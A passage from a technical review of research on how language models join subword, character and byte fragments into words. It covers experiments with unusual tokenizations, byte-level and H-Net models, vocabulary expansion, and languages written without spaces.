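These averages overstate how much performance a model keeps on tests where it can guess. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, OLMo 2 fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 42% of its score, but guessing among four answers would give about 25%, so it kept only about a seventh of its advantage over guessing. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems where guessing hardly helps, OLMo 2 fell from 73.9% to 38.1% and Qwen2.5 only from 87.3% to 78.8%.

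Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 both have vocabularies descended from GPT-4's, but their results differ widely, so the token list does not determine how well a model handles unfamiliar splits. Zheng and colleagues found that the models with higher scores on ordinary input also kept more of their performance on unfamiliar splits. All three models did worse as the splits became finer, which fits the finding that longer sequences of fragments take more layers to assemble.

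An unfamiliar split can even help. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups the digits of 1000000 as "100|000|0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped digits from the right instead, as in "1|000|000", the model's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting text into single characters raised its accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%.

### Recognising a word and continuing the text

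Given the same input, a question split into single characters, models without instruction tuning wrote nonsense. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 produced strings such as "haviin" and "hoome", and in the better model's output, fewer than a third of the words were on a list of 10,000 common English words. Further tests suggest that this was not a failure of word assembly, although it looks like one.

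Zheng and colleagues split words in unusual ways and asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to repeat them, correcting any typos. The base model succeeded in 90.8% of cases and the instruction-tuned model in 92.0%, but both did little better than chance at telling an unusual split of a correctly spelled word from a real misspelling. Both models thus recognised the words but treated them as misspelled. The base model probably continued in the same style, while instruction tuning had taught the other model to answer fluently whatever the request looked like.

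An experiment with a smaller Llama model supports this. Instruction tuning made the model robust when a template separated the request from the answer, but without the template, the share of correctly spelled words fell from 79% to 7%. Fluency is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has assembled the words it received.

Repeating a word does not show where in the network the fragments came together. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* offers more direct evidence by comparing internal vectors with the embeddings of the canonical tokens. In all the models tested, it recovered a substantial share of these tokens from text split into single characters. It also found recovery with random splits.

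But all these networks had first learned to join fragments by training on canonical tokens. The tests therefore show that the skill extends to other splits, but not that the networks would have acquired it with a different vocabulary. The fragments in the unfamiliar splits were also ordinary vocabulary entries, and single letters appear in training data whenever a text contains initials or spells out a word.

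### The same grammar from different splits

Networks can also get the same grammatical information from several ways of splitting a word. *Different Tokenization Schemes Lead to Comparable Performance in Spanish Number Agreement* (Arnett, Rivière and colleagues, 2024) studied BETO, a Spanish model with 110 million parameters. The researchers hid the article before a noun and checked whether the model gave its singular or plural form a higher probability, for example "la" or "las" before "mujeres" ("women").

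BETO's tokenizer keeps "mujeres" ("women") whole, splits "naranjas" ("oranges") before its plural ending, as "naranja|s", and splits "neuronas" ("neurons") in the middle of the stem, as "neuro|nas". The researchers also artificially split words like "mujeres" and "neuronas" at the plural ending, turning "mujeres" into "mujer|es".

| Usual form of the plural | Accuracy with usual tokens | Accuracy with artificial split |
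|---|---|---|
| Whole word | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Split before the ending | 0.97 | Not applicable |
| Split elsewhere | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Arnett and colleagues then found a direction in the model's vectors that separated singular nouns from single-token plurals. All the other plurals, including the artificially split ones, fell on the plural side, but other directions separated plurals by how they were split. The model might therefore use one mechanism for number agreement or several. The researchers leave this open because they did not intervene on the vectors to see which directions affected the choice of article.

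The task may not require word assembly. BETO is a version of BERT, so it processes text in both directions and can use a token such as "es" directly when predicting the hidden article. A noun's plural ending is enough to choose "las" over "la", even if the network never identifies the noun. "Neuro|nas" is a slightly harder case, but "nas" also ends in the plural "s". Accuracy is also close to 100%, so any differences between the splits would be hard to detect.

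### Networks that receive letters or bytes

A network that receives single letters has no subword vocabulary, so its word-level components cannot come from one. *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018) found that a character-level model can develop a specific unit that identifies word boundaries.

Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, made the task harder by training recurrent networks on text with the word boundaries removed, in more than one language. The networks learned to track the boundaries to some extent, and could also solve most of the tests of word structure, syntax and meaning that seem to require knowledge of words. Recurrent networks process a text step by step and carry a state forward, so they cannot use the attention heads that link fragments in GPT-2 and Llama 2. Tracking boundaries is also only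 part of assembling words, because a network can detect the end of "lower" without representing what the word means.

Transformers that process bytes are closer to the models in the earlier comparisons. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained one with a billion parameters and 28 layers, using the 256 byte values as its vocabulary. They had it copy phrases such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily", with and without the spaces, and recorded which letters of the original it attended to.

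In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the original words, and the model used the same position for several successive letters of the copy. This pattern remained when the researchers removed the spaces. We would expect this from premise 2 if those positions had collected information about the whole word. But the test used only ten phrases, all made of five-letter words, and that regularity could have made the pattern easier for the model to produce.

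A second experiment tested whether later layers still need a separate vector for every byte. Wang and colleagues divided the text into spans of about four bytes, with boundaries where a smaller model had found the next byte hard to predict. When they replaced the vectors in each span with their average in the last seven layers, the model performed almost as well as before. The same averaging made a subword model, whose tokens already contain several letters each, perform much worse.

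Averaging worked in the byte model only when it began at around layer 17 or later. The network may still assemble words earlier than that, because averaging mixes the vector at the end of a word with vectors from earlier letters, which could do damage even if the last position already held a complete representation.

Part of the joining was also built into the model. Each byte's input vector included learned information about the short sequences of bytes around it, so premise 1 does not apply in its usual form. Three-quarters of the layers used a recurrent mechanism instead of ordinary attention. For the first 30% of training, the network received averages of four neighbouring bytes. A byte-level transformer without these aids would be a better test.

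The same work suggests why words might be useful units even without a tokenizer. The model was almost certain of the next byte 56.6% of the time, needing less than 0.1 bits to encode it. The bytes that were hard to predict clustered near the boundaries of the units the model had formed. For example, the next few letters after "hematopoie" are easier to predict than the word after "hematopoietic".

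### Networks that choose their own boundaries

Some byte-level models group bytes before the main layers process them. *SOMBRERO* (2026) explains that the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) sets these groups' boundaries using a separate byte model's uncertainty about the next byte, so the grouping comes from outside the network. Bolmo began as a subword model that its developers converted to bytes. Finding word-joining components in it would not be an independent observation, because it could have inherited them from the subword model.

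H-Net, introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns the boundaries along with the rest of the model. Its first layers turn individual bytes into vectors, and a routing component compares neighbouring vectors and tends to place a boundary where they differ. Only the vectors at the boundaries go on to the main network, and later layers spread the results back over the bytes.

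The version of H-Net with one round of grouping placed most of its boundaries at spaces without being given a rule for them. The version with two rounds also placed boundaries at the first few letters of a word, after which the rest is often predictable. Its second round formed larger units, some containing several words, including "the backbone" and "such as". When the researchers removed spaces from the text, H-Net often still put a boundary between words.

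They also compared this with fixed rules, using the same training data and about the same amount of computation:

| Grouping | Average bytes per group | Bits per byte | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 6.0 | 0.780 | 51.6 |
| At spaces | 6.0 | 0.755 | 53.4 |
| Learned, one round | 4.8 | 0.755 | 53.6 |
| Learned, two rounds | 7.0 | 0.743 | 55.5 |

All four models predict single bytes and would have the same score before training, so Schaeffer and Koyejo's objection to comparing tokenizers by bits per byte does not apply. The fixed-length groups cut through words and gave the worst results, which supports the premise that word-sized units help with prediction. The learned groups did no better than spaces in one round and did better only in two, when the network could use units both smaller and larger than a word, so the word may not always be the most useful unit.

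H-Net had to form groups, however, because its design requires boundaries. A penalty during training also pushes the average group towards a length that the researchers chose, so the network learned only where to put the boundaries. The architecture of Wang and colleagues' model did not require grouping, so its evidence for grouping, though weaker, is more relevant to the argument.

### Changing the vocabulary after training

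Developers sometimes add tokens to a finished model or replace its tokenizer. If the word-joining layers depended closely on the old token list, they should need retraining after such a change. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier method, ReTok, that replaces the tokenizer but trains only the embeddings, leaving the body of the network frozen.

Suppose a model used to receive "low|er" and now receives "l|ower". The new embedding for "ower" has to work with heads and MLPs that learned from other fragments. If the model handles many such words correctly, its old layers can join the new fragments without changing. But training would have fitted the new embeddings to those layers, so this result would not show that a network trained with the new tokenizer from the start would develop the same layers.

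A network adapts more easily to added tokens than to a replaced tokenizer. *Defragmenting Language Models* expanded the vocabularies of Qwen and other models for 14 languages, one language at a time. It adopted Kaplan and colleagues' method of turning assembled vectors into new vocabulary entries, extended it to parts of words, and then tuned only the embeddings.

In one example, the tokenizer split the name "Layla" into "L|ay|la". The network formed "Lay" at the middle fragment by the first layer and the whole name at the last fragment by the fifth. The study found similar step-by-step assembly in languages from English to Gujarati, which uses a different script. Adding these larger units made tokenization up to three times as efficient for some languages, usually with only a small loss of accuracy.

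That success provides little evidence about the joining layers, because a word with its own token no longer needs joining. It mainly confirms that the later layers can use an assembled word as an input, as they did in Llama 2.

The method worked poorly for languages that the original model did not officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic. The study attributes this to weaker hidden representations. Training alone is therefore not enough to produce word assembly "whatever the vocabulary", since the network also needs enough text in the language.

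These experiments do not show which layers must adapt to a new tokenizer. Developers who tune only the embeddings have not shown that training the lower layers as well would be useless. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* describes unfreezing input or output layers in phases as a practice guided by empirical rules of thumb. A more informative experiment would replace the tokenizer, retrain one group of layers at a time, and measure how well the model assembles words in each case.

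### What separately trained vocabularies have in common

Defenders of the shared-vocabulary explanation have a good reply to much of this evidence. Developers who train their own vocabularies still tend to split text at spaces, attach each space to the start of the following word, run BPE and use a lot of English web text, so two vocabularies can differ in thousands of entries and still give a network the same kind of problem.

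For example, a head that identifies word fragments by their missing leading space and connects them to the previous token would be useful with most of these vocabularies. The shared convention of marking where words start could then explain why the head recurs in models with different token lists. The five vocabularies in the twelve-model comparison are therefore separate observations for questions about particular tokens, but not for questions about this convention.

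This objection also applies to non-canonical splits. Zheng and colleagues only divided existing tokens further, so no fragment contained parts of two words. The networks had also learned from text whose tokenization kept words separate.

Byte-level models avoid the tokenizer's conventions, but written English still puts spaces between words. The networks tested by Wang and colleagues and by the H-Net team had learned from text with spaces, which were removed only from the test inputs. Hahn and Baroni's networks learned from text without spaces, so they are the best evidence here that a network can find words without them, although these networks were of an older type and succeeded only partly.

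### Tokens that cross spaces

SuperBPE, a variant of BPE, drops one of the shared conventions by allowing merges across spaces, so "New York" or "such as" can become one token. It does this only after building the first part of its vocabulary like ordinary BPE. In one released version, described by Schaeffer and Koyejo, the first 180,000 of 200,000 entries follow the usual rule, so rare words will still be split into several tokens.

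A model with this tokenizer has to join the fragments of rare words, as other models do, but it may also have to separate the words inside a token. If "New York" is one token and "New Yorkers" begins with another, the network needs to connect them without receiving "New" as a separate token both times. The common-problem argument predicts heads that join fragments. It is less clear whether having to separate words would lead the network to represent each word or to treat the whole phrase as one.

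Zheng and colleagues cite work which found that models with tokenizers of this kind keep their knowledge of characters and do better on some tasks. Those results concern outputs, and none of the studies here traces the joining heads or MLPs in a SuperBPE model. Comparing SuperBPE models with ordinary ones by bits per byte would not reveal these mechanisms either, since Schaeffer and Koyejo calculate that the released SuperBPE tokenizer is ahead of its BPE counterpart by 0.88 bits per byte before the network has learned anything.

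### Text without spaces between words

Chinese does not put spaces between words, so it can be unclear which subword is the last in a word. The name 北京大学 (Peking University) consists of 北京, "Beijing", and 大学, "university". A network could treat it as one word or two, and the second character, 京, ends a word only if there are two.

On a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the version of H-Net with two rounds of grouping scored 66.3%, compared with 62.9% for a version that used a fixed rule based on spaces and similar characters and 59.9% for a transformer with Llama 3's tokenizer. Its groups averaged 5.8 bytes, or almost two Chinese characters, a common word length. But *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* reports only losses and accuracy for Chinese, so the boundaries may not coincide with words.

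*Defragmenting Language Models* included Burmese, which puts spaces mainly between phrases. The network could write out many longer strings from the vectors of their fragments, and the new tokens made the text much shorter with a small loss of accuracy. However, the study treated each stretch separated by pre-tokenization as a word, and in Burmese these stretches need not be words. The result shows that the network combines fragments into larger units, but not that it favours words over other frequent strings.

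Busigin and Pinter tested only English, but their method would also work for Chinese. The words 火车 ("train") and 汽车 ("car") end in the same character. In a model that has both words as single tokens, researchers could split each into its two characters and copy the attention output at 车 from the 火车 run into the 汽车 run. If the final vector moved from "car" towards "train", as "error" moved towards "poor" in Llama 2, attention would be carrying the same kind of information in a language whose writing does not mark where words begin.
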